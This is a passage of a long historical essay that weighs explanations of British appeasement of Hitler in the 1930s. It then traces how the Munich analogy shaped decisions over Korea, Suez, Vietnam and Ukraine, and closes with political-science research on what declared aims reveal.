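The main objection is that the same ministers were rearming. *The Appeasement Puzzle and Competition Neglect* (Pischedda, 2022) reports that by early 1938 defence spending had risen by about 40 per cent in a year and was due to rise faster. Peden points out in *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* that Britain won the Battle of Britain with aircraft that Chamberlain's government had ordered. Chamberlain also voiced doubts about Hitler, telling his private secretary that he would be content if Hitler kept the declaration they had both signed at Munich, and that a breach would at least prove to everyone that Hitler was "totally cynical and untrustworthy".

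This objection defeats only the version of the theory in which ministers had no doubts at all. Someone who thinks a settlement has a 70 per cent chance of lasting will still buy fighters in case it fails. Chamberlain could have rearmed as a precaution and still badly overestimated the chance that Hitler would keep his word. His statement of March 1939 suggests that he did.

### Buying time

Ripsman and Levy think the traditional account defines appeasement wrongly. Scholars usually define it as satisfying a rival's grievances to avoid war for the foreseeable future, so anyone who appeases seems by definition to expect lasting peace. Ripsman and Levy define it as a series of one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. A state might make such concessions to resolve grievances, to quiet a lesser enemy while it deals with a greater one, or to gain time to rearm and find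 allies. They argue that Britain made them mainly to gain time.

Christopher Layne, whose work Pischedda compares with Ripsman and Levy's, agrees with them that Chamberlain wanted time to rearm. But he thinks Chamberlain was trying to prevent a war, while they think British leaders were preparing for one they expected. In Layne's account, bombers would threaten Germany with heavy damage, and fighters and guns would deny it a quick victory from the air, so Germany would prefer to negotiate.

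Plenty of evidence indicates that ministers felt unready. In March 1938 Halifax said Britain was reluctant to warn Germany because British plans for attack and defence were "not sufficiently advanced", and Chamberlain later told Daladier that Britain had only just begun to rearm. Pischedda notes that Chamberlain gave the same reasons in public and in letters to his sisters, so they were probably not just an excuse for concessions.

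But these statements do not show that ministers expected a war. A minister who hoped for permanent peace and one who expected war in 1940 could both have called March 1938 a bad time to fight. Ripsman and Levy's argument depends on the stronger claim that British leaders did not believe concessions would avert a war. That claim fits the Cabinet's discussions in March 1936, when nobody defended Hitler's good faith, but it is much harder to reconcile with what Chamberlain told his Cabinet in March 1939.

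The speed of the change in March 1939 is also a problem for Ripsman and Levy's argument. Britain's forces were hardly stronger on 31 March, when it guaranteed Poland, than on 14 March, just before the occupation of Prague. If a lack of arms had been the main constraint on ministers, the occupation should not have moved them so far so fast. Ripsman and Levy's defenders could reply that British military intelligence had become more hopeful early that year because of signs of poor German morale and economic strain, although the balance of forces had worsened. That may have made the guarantee easier to give, but when Chamberlain explained the new policy to the Cabinet, he talked about Hitler's worthless assurances.

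Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick replied to Ripsman and Levy's article the next year. The journal printed their exchange with Ripsman and Levy as *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009).

### Security against domestic priorities

*When States Appease* (Peter Trubowitz and Peter Harris, 2015) emphasises leaders caught between security and domestic priorities. These leaders face a serious foreign threat but have strong political reasons to spend money at home, so concessions look like a way to reduce the threat without paying to counter it.

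Britain's public finances had changed enormously since it last prepared to fight Germany. *New Perspectives on Appeasement* gives figures from the historian Paul Kennedy.

| Share of British public spending | 1913 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 29.9% | 10.5% |
| Social services | 33% | 46.6% |
| National debt | 6.1% | 21.4% |

Restoring defence to its old share would have required the government to cut social services, default on its debts or raise taxes steeply during a depression. Britain also had to prepare for more than one enemy. The National WWII Museum's *Sympathy for the Neville* argues that a war with Germany, Italy or Japan would probably have led the other two to attack British possessions.

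Ministers also had military reasons for limiting the arms budget, which complicates this explanation. They thought Britain could beat Germany only in a long war, in which the empire's wealth and a naval blockade would gradually give it the advantage. If Britain had bankrupted itself by rearming, it would have lost that advantage. On 16 February 1938 the Cabinet approved a plan to keep rearmament affordable and began discussing the threat to Austria the same day. It is very hard to tell how far ministers were protecting voters from higher taxes and how far they were saving money for the war.

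Britain's limited budget also cannot explain why Chamberlain trusted Hitler's promises, since a government short of money can make concessions to someone it considers a liar.

### Leaving Germany out of the forecast

Pischedda accepts that ministers wanted time, but asks why Britain and France fell behind Germany during it. He cites an index of military, industrial and demographic strength on which Germany's share of the great powers' total rose from 14 per cent in 1934 to 24 per cent in 1939, while Britain's rose only from 9.5 to 13 per cent. Britain and France together were ahead of Germany in 1934 and well behind it by 1939.

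Pischedda proposes that ministers never compared how fast the two sides were growing, rather than that they made the comparison and got it wrong. Psychologists call this competition neglect, the habit of concentrating on one's own abilities and forgetting what competitors will do. In an experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, too many people entered a contest of skill, apparently without considering that their opponents had also chosen to enter because they were good at it. A chairman of Walt Disney Studios gave a similar explanation for why film companies released so many expensive films on the same holiday weekends.

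Pischedda thinks people do this by answering an easier question than the one they face. A government deciding when to fight should ask whether it will be stronger relative to its enemy later. It may instead ask whether it could fix its own weaknesses given time, and the answer is nearly always yes.

Suppose Britain's strength is 4 and Germany's is 6, and in two years they will be 7 and 12. Britain will fall from 67 per cent of Germany's strength to 58 per cent, but a minister who compares Britain's future strength with Germany's present strength will conclude that Britain is overtaking Germany.

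Miscalculation is an unlikely explanation because British intelligence was pessimistic. Air intelligence had predicted that German expansion would peak in 1937 and that Britain would catch up by 1939, but it abandoned this forecast in the autumn of 1936. In February 1937 a War Office report estimated that the German army would grow by 15 divisions a year. The French army was hardly growing, and Britain still planned to send only two divisions to the continent. By October 1937 the British air force was proposing to have roughly the same front-line strength in the summer of 1941 as it expected Germany to have in late 1938. Pischedda found no sign that ministers disputed these estimates. The estimates also weaken Ripsman and Levy's explanation, since they left little basis after 1936 for believing that rearmament would reverse the balance by the end of the decade.

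Pischedda's best evidence is the Cabinet meeting of 22 March 1938, ten days after German troops entered Austria. The chiefs of staff had reported that nobody could defend Czechoslovakia, and Halifax and Chamberlain proposed pressing its government to make concessions. One minister, unnamed in the minutes, agreed that Britain was short of aircraft and guns, but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He warned that within a couple of years Germany might be able to draw on the countries it dominated and survive a long war, so he wanted to guarantee Czechoslovakia at once. His colleagues answered that in two years the air force would have modern aircraft and the anti-aircraft defences modern weapons, but they did not address how much stronger Germany might be by then. Duff Cooper had raised much the same objection during the Rhineland crisis, and no reply to him was recorded.

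This evidence is only suggestive. Ministers heard the objection clearly and set it aside, so they had not just overlooked Germany's growth. Pischedda's explanation is that fighting before being ready feels so wrong that people resist arguments for it. That is plausible, but a minister who did not want to fight in any year would have behaved the same way. We cannot tell from the minutes whether ministers forgot to compare the two sides or did not care how the comparison came out.

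Layne's account suggests another defence of the ministers. If Britain needed only enough fighters and guns to survive a bombing campaign, it could reach that standard even as Germany's overall lead grew. But Pischedda, drawing on the official historian Norman Gibbs, notes that radar and the new fighters hardly came up in the arguments over air force programmes, even though supporters of air defence had every reason to mention them.

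Pischedda concedes that Britain is an easy case for his theory, because it was weak and satisfied with what it had, which made war especially unattractive. He sees signs of the same habit in the German generals who opposed attacking Czechoslovakia in 1938 because the army was not ready. Hitler made the comparison that the British Cabinet had avoided, replying that if Germany waited until it was fully prepared, its opponents would be prepared too.

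### How politicians and officers judged intentions

Yarhi-Milo studied the question that comes before any decision about timing, which is how a government works out what an adversary wants. She classified the intentions that observers attributed to an adversary as expansionist, opportunistic or satisfied with the status quo. An opportunist would like more power but will not pursue it when the cost looks high. She then tested three theses about the evidence observers use:

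- **Capabilities:** they infer intentions from the adversary's armed forces, and especially from large changes in them.
- **Behaviour:** they rely on costly actions other than arming, such as leaving a binding international institution, intervening in a weaker state or signing an arms control treaty.
- **Selective attention:** politicians rely on evidence that fits their expectations and on vivid experiences, above all face-to-face meetings, while intelligence organisations rely on what they are best at measuring, which is usually weapons.

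The third thesis is her own. To test the theses, she read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. She checked whether people's opinions changed when each thesis predicted they would, and whether people justified their views with the kind of evidence it predicted. Her three cases were American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Germany before the war.

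During Jimmy Carter's presidency, the Soviet Union built up its forces, signed an arms control treaty in June 1979, and invaded Afghanistan that December. The invasion drastically changed Carter's view of Soviet intentions. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had thought the Soviets expansionist well before the invasion, and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still considered them merely opportunistic afterward.

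Reagan's second term should have been an easy case for the behaviour thesis, because Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of very large concessions. By mid-1988, Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had fundamentally changed their minds about Soviet intentions. They cited those concessions, but also relied heavily on their impressions of Gorbachev from meeting him. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, discounted everything Gorbachev did. The intelligence agencies kept focusing on Soviet weapons and treated his arms control proposals as a trick. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

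The capabilities thesis should have explained the British case easily, since Germany was rearming at an unprecedented rate. Rearmament alarmed British politicians and limited their options, but it was not their main evidence of what Germany wanted. Some of them responded to costly actions, as the behaviour thesis predicts, though they disagreed about what the actions meant. Chamberlain, Halifax, Eden and Henderson all drew important conclusions from meeting Germans.

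The British chiefs of staff judged the German threat by military strength and readiness. In 1934 they thought Germany would not risk a war with Britain while it was the weaker side. They became more worried about Germany's intentions from the autumn of 1936, when they realised it was aiming for superiority. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. In November 1938 the military attaché in Berlin, who also went by readiness, said war was likely in the autumn of 1939, when the German forces would reach peak efficiency.

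Yarhi-Milo does not judge whether any of these assessments were correct, because she says she would first have to establish what Hitler and the Soviet leaders believed they intended at the time. Her study therefore cannot show that personal impressions are a worse guide than counting weapons. The outcomes do not show this either, since Chamberlain's impression of Hitler misled him badly but Reagan's impression of Gorbachev served him better than his agencies' estimates did.

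It is also difficult to prove that people who disagreed about the same evidence were biased. Suppose that before the Rhineland crisis Vansittart put the chance of unlimited German aims at 80 per cent and Chamberlain put it at 20 per cent. If Germany was certain to march with unlimited aims and 90 per cent likely to march with limited ones, as assumed earlier, the march should have raised their estimates only to about 82 and 22 per cent, and two rational men would still have disagreed. Chamberlain's trust in Hitler after Berchtesgaden is stronger support for the selective attention thesis, because either a liar or an honest man could have made that impression on him.

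Yarhi-Milo acknowledges other limits. Her thesis cannot predict when someone will change his mind. The British chiefs of staff are an imperfect test because the Foreign Office, not the armed services, was responsible for political intelligence. The occupation of Prague both damaged Germany's interests and personally humiliated Chamberlain, so his change of mind does not show which mattered more.

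### Which kind of dismissal was it?

None of these explanations relies on ministers' ignorance of Hitler's published aims. Ministers did not know what he told his generals in private, but they had been given the substance of *Mein Kampf*. The explanations differ on whether ministers disbelieved what they had read or believed it but delayed acting.

| Explanation | Sense of "dismissed" | What might have changed policy |
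|---|---|---|
| Wishful thinking | Did not believe | A lower estimate of the chance that Hitler would stop |
| Buying time | Believed, but delayed | Earlier rearmament and firmer alliances |
| Domestic priorities | Believed, but delayed | Public consent to higher defence spending |
| Competition neglect | Believed, but delayed | Forecasts of both sides' strength |
| Selective attention | Some disbelieved, others did not | More weight on conduct, less on personal impressions |

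The evidence supports different explanations at different points in the decade. The wish to gain time explains the Cabinet's position in 1936 fairly well, and competition neglect fits the meeting of March 1938. Wishful thinking best explains Chamberlain's own position in September 1938, and Yarhi-Milo shows how he came to think that way. Other ministers in the same meetings expected the worst but still agreed to wait.

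Ministers who believed in the threat but lacked the means to meet it needed more divisions, more aircraft and dependable allies, and had to begin securing them years before the crisis. Taking Hitler's speeches more seriously would not have stopped the Cabinet from cutting the army programme in 1934, because the ministers who cut it already agreed on who the enemy was.

Taking Hitler seriously did not guarantee good judgment about how to stop him. The historian Ernest May, quoted in *New Perspectives on Appeasement*, thought the opponents of appeasement had illusions of their own. They believed that the threat of war would deter Hitler, and "few suspected that Hitler wanted war."

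## How Munich became a rule, and the results of following it

In the summer of 1940, while Britain waited for a German invasion, the London journalists Michael Foot, Frank Owen and Peter Howard wrote *Guilty Men*, which named the people they held responsible for the danger. They met on the roof of the Daily Express building, where they all worked, and finished the book in four days. Tribune's *Guilty Men at 80* (2020) credits Foot with most of the writing. They signed it "Cato" because their employer, Lord Beaverbrook, had just joined the Cabinet and was possessive of his staff's time.

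*Guilty Men* attacked fifteen men, by the count in LSE's *Book Review*, some of whom never recovered their reputations. It accused Chamberlain of trusting Hitler and failing to rearm. As Peden notes, it also repeated the Labour Party's older complaints that the government had let Japan take Manchuria and Italy take Ethiopia. The book was a polemic written in an emergency, without access to the Cabinet papers, so it explained the policy by the weakness of the men who made it.

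Officials who had served under Baldwin and Chamberlain came to blame them too. In January 1943 Sir Orme Sargent of the Foreign Office told a colleague that he was designing a plaque for Britain's bombed monuments. In its inscription he blamed the two men for hiding the truth from the nation "because it was unpleasant" (quoted in Bouverie, 2023, *Churchill, Appeasement, and the Lessons of History*).

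Winston Churchill gave the story its lasting form in 1948, in the first volume of his war memoirs. Schwandt's *The Unnecessary War?* quotes the preface, in which Churchill recalled telling President Roosevelt that the war should be called "The Unnecessary War", because no war had been easier to stop. In November 1940 he had told his daughter Mary that a dispatch would have been enough to stop it in 1933 or 1934, an ultimatum in 1935, and general mobilisation by Britain and France in 1936.

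The evidence about the Rhineland does not support that much confidence, and Churchill himself was less confident at the time. Peden lists historians' findings that Churchill accepted the reoccupation after it happened and was still open to colonial concessions in December 1937. David Reynolds, who studied how Churchill wrote the memoirs, found that omissions and careful phrasing made his alternatives look more plausible than they were.

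Foot and Churchill were writing about Hitler, but later politicians turned their argument into a general rule that concessions encourage dictators, so other countries should resist them at once. Churchill himself, however, told the Commons in December 1950 that appeasement could be good or bad depending on the circumstances, and that appeasement from strength was "magnanimous and noble".

### Korea, 1950

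North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Its leader, Kim Il-sung, and the South's president, Syngman Rhee, had each openly wanted to unify the country under his own government, and Rhee had talked of marching north. An observer could not have predicted from their declared aims which of them would attack.

President Truman wrote in his memoirs that communism was acting in Korea as Hitler and the Japanese had acted before the Second World War, and that a third world war would follow if nobody challenged it. He was partly right. Stalin had approved Kim's plan to invade, and the American-led defence saved South Korea. But Soviet records that became available after the Cold War show that Stalin had put Kim off for about a year and wanted to avoid fighting the United States. His opportunism bore little resemblance to Hitler's willingness to risk a general war.

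In the autumn Truman's forces went on into North Korea to unify the country. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed the old border. Truman's government was determined not to repeat the mistakes of the 1930s, but it dismissed this specific deterrent threat as a bluff. China attacked within weeks, and the war lasted until July 1953, ending with the front line close to the old border.

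### Suez, 1956

Gamal Abdel Nasser, one of the officers who overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, published a short book, *The Philosophy of the Revolution*, about two years before the Suez crisis. He called it a "reconnaissance-patrol", an attempt to discover who Egyptians were and what their role in history was. He placed Egypt within the Arab, African and Islamic circles. In a famous passage, he imagined a role wandering through the Arab world in search of a hero, and wrote that only Egypt could play it. He thought the Arabs were stronger than they realised because of their common ties, their position on the world's trade routes and their oil, which he put at half the world's proved reserves.

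Guy Mollet, the French prime minister, called the book Nasser's *Mein Kampf*. Time's *Role in Search of a Hero* called the comparison "pat, but overreaching", although it also said the book showed an unstable man "intoxicated with vast ambitions".

Nasser plainly wanted to lead the Arabs and free them from foreign control. He did not argue that Egypt had to conquer land to survive, or propose to defeat its enemies one at a time. A worried European could reasonably have noticed that he treated oil as a source of power, but the book also supported quite different readings. Mollet thought Nasser was following a plan. A document in the CIA's files instead quoted his remark about how easy it is to appeal to people's emotions, and explained the seizure of the canal as an improvised attempt to save his prestige by distracting from a diplomatic humiliation.

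On 19 July 1956, the United States humiliated Nasser by withdrawing its offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam. A week later he nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose shareholders were mainly British and French, and promised to compensate them. The British Cabinet met the next day. In the minutes, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis*, ministers admitted that from a narrow legal point of view his action was "no more than a decision to buy out the shareholders". They decided to argue instead that the canal was an international asset and that Egyptians lacked the skill to run it, and they agreed that Britain should use force if political pressure failed.

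Anthony Eden, now prime minister, was preparing to fight over an act that his own Cabinet thought hard to call illegal, though in 1936 he had discouraged France from responding to a clear breach of two treaties. Bouverie believes the memory of the Rhineland haunted him. Eden had certainly formed his view of Nasser before the canal was at issue. According to *Suez*, a history of the crisis, he told President Eisenhower in March that "a policy of appeasement will bring us nothing in Egypt".

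Eden's comparisons were more careful than Mollet's, at least at first. He wrote to Eisenhower in August that he had "never thought Nasser a Hitler", because Nasser had "no warlike people behind him", but he thought Mussolini was a closer parallel. He explained in *Message From Prime Minister Eden to President Eisenhower*, at the beginning of October, that Nasser was in Russian hands "just as Mussolini was in Hitler's", and that showing him weakness would only bring Nasser and the Russians closer together.

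But in between, on 6 September, Eden sent Eisenhower a letter that did compare Nasser's methods to Hitler's. Sir Ivone Kirkpatrick, the senior official at the Foreign Office, who had served in the Berlin embassy in the 1930s, had drafted it. Eden wrote that Hitler had advanced in a series of planned moves, and called the canal seizure "the opening gambit" in a similar campaign. He predicted that Nasser would next inspire young officers to revolt in Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Syria and Iraq, and would then be able to deny oil to western Europe.

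The evidence for this plan was thin. British intelligence had a good source on an Egyptian network in Libya that was preparing to sabotage British forces, but officials on the spot thought the network's purpose was to stop Britain from using Libya to invade Egypt. Eden's government also claimed that King Saud feared a victory for Nasser, but the king was then asking the Americans to lift their economic measures against Egypt.

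France had reasons for fighting Nasser that had little to do with Munich. The Spectator's *The attitude of France* (1959) reports that Mollet and his colleagues regarded Nasser as another Hitler, but also that since 1955 he had been helping the Algerian rebellion against French rule. France had recently lost Indochina, Morocco and Tunisia. Ministers might sincerely have believed the comparison, but it also let them present a colonial war as a defence of Europe.

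One week after the nationalisation, the French journalist Gilles Martinet asked what threat could be making western governments hesitate. In 1938 the threat had been German military power, backed by Europe's leading industry. Egypt had almost no industry, and Martinet (1956), in *Munich is not on the Nile*, rated its army below Israel's. He thought western capitalists really feared that other former colonies would nationalise foreign property too. He also thought Nasser would probably have left the canal company alone for the time being if he had received the money for the dam. Martinet was a left-wing supporter of the nationalisation and may have been too quick to rule out wider ambitions. But his point about Egypt's weakness did not depend on Nasser's motives, and Eden had partly conceded it when he said that Nasser had no warlike people behind him.

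People who accepted the comparison with the dictators still disagreed about whether to go to war. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, told the Commons on 2 August that Nasser's behaviour was familiar from Mussolini and Hitler. He then wrote to Eden that Nasser had so far only made a threat, which did not justify war. Eisenhower told Eden on 8 September that they agreed in their "estimates of his intentions and purposes" but differed in what they expected force to achieve. He wanted to isolate Nasser gradually, through economic pressure and Arab rivalries. *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden* had already argued that the united opinion of the canal's main users would put pressure on Nasser.

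Eden could have tested whether Nasser's aims were limited. In early September Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, took Nasser a plan for international control of the canal. Nasser rejected it as "collective colonialism", but he offered to negotiate over tolls and free passage. Menzies left that offer out of his report to Eden. In mid-September most of the company's foreign pilots walked out, with the agreement of the British and French governments, and Egypt kept the ships moving without them. This disproved the Cabinet's prediction that Egyptians could not run the canal. Neither result ruled out a larger plan, but one would expect both from a government that wanted the canal and its revenue. By then Eden was looking for a pretext to attack.

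Britain and France created a pretext by secretly arranging for Israel to invade Egypt, which it did on 29 October. They then bombed Egyptian airfields and, a week after the invasion, landed troops at Port Said, supposedly to separate the two sides. The United States and the Soviet Union both demanded a ceasefire. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, told the Cabinet on 6 November that Britain had lost £100 million of its reserves in a week. The true figure was £31.7 million, but the American Treasury was also applying pressure, and Eden stopped the operation. Egypt had blocked the canal, and several European countries had to ration petrol. Eden resigned in January 1957. *What's the context?* calls the outcome a humiliation for him.

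Even a military success would have left Britain governing a hostile Egypt or looking for Egyptians willing to govern it on Britain's behalf. Walter Monckton, the defence minister, had warned the Cabinet in August that once troops were in Egypt, it would not be easy to get them out. Eden's defenders can say that the Americans stopped the invasion before it had a chance to work, but Monckton's warning had given the Cabinet a reason to doubt that it would.

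Some of what Eden predicted happened. Egypt and Syria united in February 1958, and army officers overthrew Iraq's pro-British monarchy that July. But Syria left the union after three years, and Iraq's new rulers became Nasser's rivals. Nasser's ambitions were real, but he never had the power that Eden's letter attributed to him. Using force also caused some of the harm it was supposed to prevent, since Egypt closed the canal only after the attack began. Gilmour (1960), in *Half Circle*, thought that Eden and his colleagues had been so afraid of repeating the last mistake that they failed to notice the situation was new.

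### Vietnam, 1965

North Vietnam's declared aim was to unify Vietnam under communist rule. President Johnson inferred a much larger danger, and expected other countries to fall in turn. He told the historian Doris Kearns that abandoning South Vietnam would have meant doing what Chamberlain did, "giving a fat reward to aggression".

American officials soon found a text to support this view. In September 1965 the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, published an essay on "people's war" that described the world's poor countries surrounding the rich ones, the way Mao's peasant armies had surrounded China's cities. Some officials in Washington compared it to *Mein Kampf*. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, read it more closely. They noticed how heavily Lin stressed that revolutionaries had to rely on their own efforts, and took this to mean that the Vietnamese should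 not expect Chinese troops. Johnson had already decided in July to send large ground forces, so the essay could only confirm what his advisers believed.

More than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died in the Vietnam War, and North Vietnam won in 1975. Communists also took power in Laos and Cambodia, but the rest of South-East Asia did not follow. In 1979 Vietnam was at war with China.

Sceptics suspect that leaders choose such comparisons afterwards, to sell decisions they made for other reasons. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested this in *Analogies at War* (1992), using the records of Johnson's private deliberations and interviews with former officials. He found that officials used the same comparisons in memoranda the public was never meant to see. Khong argues that an analogy first helps a leader define a situation, judge what is at stake and think of a response.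 It then helps the leader assess how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

Khong concluded that Munich mainly convinced Johnson's advisers that the stakes were enormous, and that the Korean War had more influence on what they did. They took from Korea that American troops could save the southern half of a divided country, but that pushing too hard against the north would bring in China. These lessons help explain why Johnson rejected both withdrawal and an all-out attack on North Vietnam, and chose ground troops and gradually heavier bombing. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, failed to persuade his colleagues that South Vietnam was nothing like South Korea and that they should study France's defeat in Indochina in 1954.

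Private records do not completely rule out the sceptics' view, because officials also try to persuade one another. Khong's evidence is more convincing on the form of the intervention than on the decision to intervene. An adviser who only wanted an excuse for fighting could have cited Munich, but Munich would have given him no reason to avoid provoking China.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich found a similar effect among people who had no policy to defend. In one experiment from *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked students in a Stanford course on international conflict what the United States should do in an invented crisis, in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democratic neighbour. He kept the essential facts the same for everyone but varied details that should not have affected the answer.

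| Detail | Second World War version | Vietnam version |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees' transport | Boxcars on freight trains | Small boats |
| Name for the expected invasion | Blitzkrieg | Quickstrike |
| Briefing room | Winston Churchill Hall | Dean Rusk Hall |
| President's home state | New York, like Roosevelt | Texas, like Johnson |

Students who had read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention than those who had read the Vietnam version. Yet they did not rate the crisis as any more similar to the Second World War, so the details seem to have influenced them without their noticing. Students answering a questionnaire are weak evidence of how a cabinet would decide with weeks to think and lives at stake. But the experiment shows that incidental details, such as a boxcar or a moustache, can lead people to apply the lesson of Munich even when the rival's aims and power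 are nothing like Hitler's.

### "We will bury you"

Less than two weeks after the Suez ceasefire, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told western diplomats at a reception in Moscow that history was on his side. "We will bury you", he added, and several ambassadors walked out. Many Americans took the phrase as a threat to destroy them.

Khrushchev was boasting that communism would outlive capitalism. Marx had written that capitalism produces its own gravediggers, and in 1963 Khrushchev said he had not meant to bury anyone with a shovel, because the West's own workers would do it. That explanation alone would deserve little trust, since Hitler also explained away his hostile words when it suited him. Khrushchev's speech to his party's congress in February 1956, in which he said that war between the two systems was not inevitable, is better evidence because he gave it before he had an embarrassing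 remark to excuse.

Khrushchev's phrase was a prophecy about capitalism, not a war plan, but he was still dangerous. His army had just crushed an uprising in Hungary, and in 1962 he secretly placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. Nobody could have predicted either action from the phrase. In response to the missiles, President Kennedy told Americans that the 1930s had taught "a clear lesson" about unchecked aggression. He blockaded Cuba but also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Bouverie thinks the promise was arguably appeasement and helped prevent a nuclear war.

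### Putin's essay

On 12 July 2021 Vladimir Putin published an essay called *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians*. He argued that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, that the Soviet Union had created modern Ukraine largely on historically Russian land, and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

People who took the essay seriously were better prepared than those who believed Russian officials' denials that winter that they planned to attack. Putin had claimed the right to decide Ukraine's future, and he went to war over it. But he did not announce an invasion in the essay, and he ended it by writing that Ukraine's citizens would decide what their country would be. Readers could learn his general aims from it, as readers of *Mein Kampf* could learn Hitler's in 1936, but not when he would act on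 them.

Other evidence indicated when the invasion would come. By the end of 2021 Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and the American and British governments were warning publicly of an invasion. French intelligence doubted it. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. They judged the cost correctly but wrongly assumed that it would stop Putin.

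Bouverie's list of signs that the West should have heeded consists entirely of actions, including Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008, its seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its use of a chemical weapon in Salisbury in 2018. Putin's essay made those actions easier to interpret, but without them it might have looked like only a politician's bad history.

### The declarations nobody counts

Other declarations came to nothing. Chiang Kai-shek spent a quarter of a century in Taiwan promising to reconquer mainland China. The Irish constitution of 1937 claimed Northern Ireland as national territory, but no Irish government tried to enforce the claim by invasion, and Irish voters agreed to give it up in 1998.

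Forgetting the declarations that did not lead to war can make declarations look far more dangerous than they are. Suppose that 200 governments announce a claim to a neighbour's land and 10 of them go to war for it. If people remember all 10 but only 2 of the other 190, they will think that 83 per cent of such announcements lead to war, when the true figure is 5 per cent. A government that resists whenever it thinks the probability of war is above 10 per cent would therefore resist these announcements, though it would not if it knew the true figure.

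Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because some declarations are not carried out for reasons unrelated to whether the speaker meant them. Chiang was too weak to carry out his promise. The United States withheld tanks and combat aircraft from Rhee's army before 1950 partly because it feared he would attack the North. If Rhee meant his threats, they should be counted as real threats that others stopped him from carrying out.

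Critics of the Munich analogy can make a similar mistake by remembering only Suez and Vietnam. Leaders also invoked the 1930s before the Falklands War of 1982, the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo campaign of 1999, all of which are usually considered successes. Bouverie notes that these wars had limited and attainable objectives. This suggests that a leader can be right to resist aggression even if the comparison with Hitler is poor, as long as he does not conclude from it that the enemy must be totally defeated.

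Jeffrey Record, a strategist at the US Air War College, reaches a harsher verdict in *Appeasement Reconsidered* (2005). He argues that no later enemy of the United States has combined unlimited territorial ambition, great military power and an eagerness to gamble with it, as Hitler did. Stalin had the power but was cautious, Mao was reckless but weak, and Ho Chi Minh's aims were local. Record accepts that a lesser threat can justify force, but he argues that comparing each of these men to Hitler makes presidents overstate the danger, which draws them towards war when deterrence or negotiation might serve them better. Donald Rumsfeld, for example, cited *Mein Kampf* in August 2002 while arguing for what became the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

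Record's comparison benefits from hindsight, which he himself warns against. Truman could not have known in June 1950 how cautious Stalin would turn out to be, but he could see that the Soviet Union was powerful. That alone made the Munich analogy more reasonable for Korea than for Egypt six years later.

Record also argues that threats could not have stopped Hitler for long, because he wanted war, though he credits some threats, including the British warning of September 1938, with a temporary effect. On his account, only Hitler's assassination or a preventive war that crippled Germany or brought down its government would have avoided the Second World War, and neither was a practical option for Britain or France. If he is right, the 1930s are an awkward example for politicians who cite them in favour of standing firm.

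## What research says a stated aim can prove

Hitler, Nasser, Khrushchev and Putin all declared large ambitions, but their words alone did not reveal which would start a war of conquest. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tried to work out what an observer can learn from a declared aim.

### Signals, costs and audiences

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a state can manipulate to give a particular impression, from indices, such as its population or resources, which it cannot (Trager 2016, *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*). A speech is a signal. An index is more reliable, but only if the observer can measure it. In March 1935 Hitler falsely told British ministers that his air force had already caught up with Britain's, and they had no quick way to check.

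In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that people fit new evidence to what they already believe and tend to see another government's conduct as more planned than it is. A published programme encourages both errors because a reader can fit almost any later event into it. Guy Mollet did this when he took Nasser's seizure of the Suez Canal as a step in a plan.

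Observers may also disagree about what the same evidence means. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of an official who believes that governments start wars to distract people from trouble at home. That official will take riots in a rival's capital as a warning of aggression, but a colleague who doesn't hold that belief will not.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) described two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. Such a threat does little harm to a leader who means to carry it out, but is risky for one who is bluffing. A leader who is willing to fight should therefore make the most explicit threat available. Trager points out that leaders often hedge anyway, and that theorists have not explained why.

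Dictators may have to worry about public opinion too. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. A vague boast can therefore win approval without committing the speaker to act. By this standard, Hitler's public threat to take the Sudetenland starting on 1 October 1938 was better evidence of his next move than anything in *Mein Kampf*, which gave no dates.

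### Why a private statement can inform

Diplomats do much of their talking in private, where voters cannot punish a bluff, yet governments seem to learn a great deal from these conversations. Trager found that about half of the inferences British policymakers recorded between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters.

Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) explains how this can happen through a case from 1876. Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The reply did Germany no direct harm and committed it to nothing in public, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

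Trager argues that a state that feels threatened can arm, find new allies or strike first, as well as give in or stand firm. Bismarck, the German chancellor, knew that even a hint of a threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France. Germany would not have taken that risk if it cared little about Austria, so taking it gave Russia some evidence that Germany did care.

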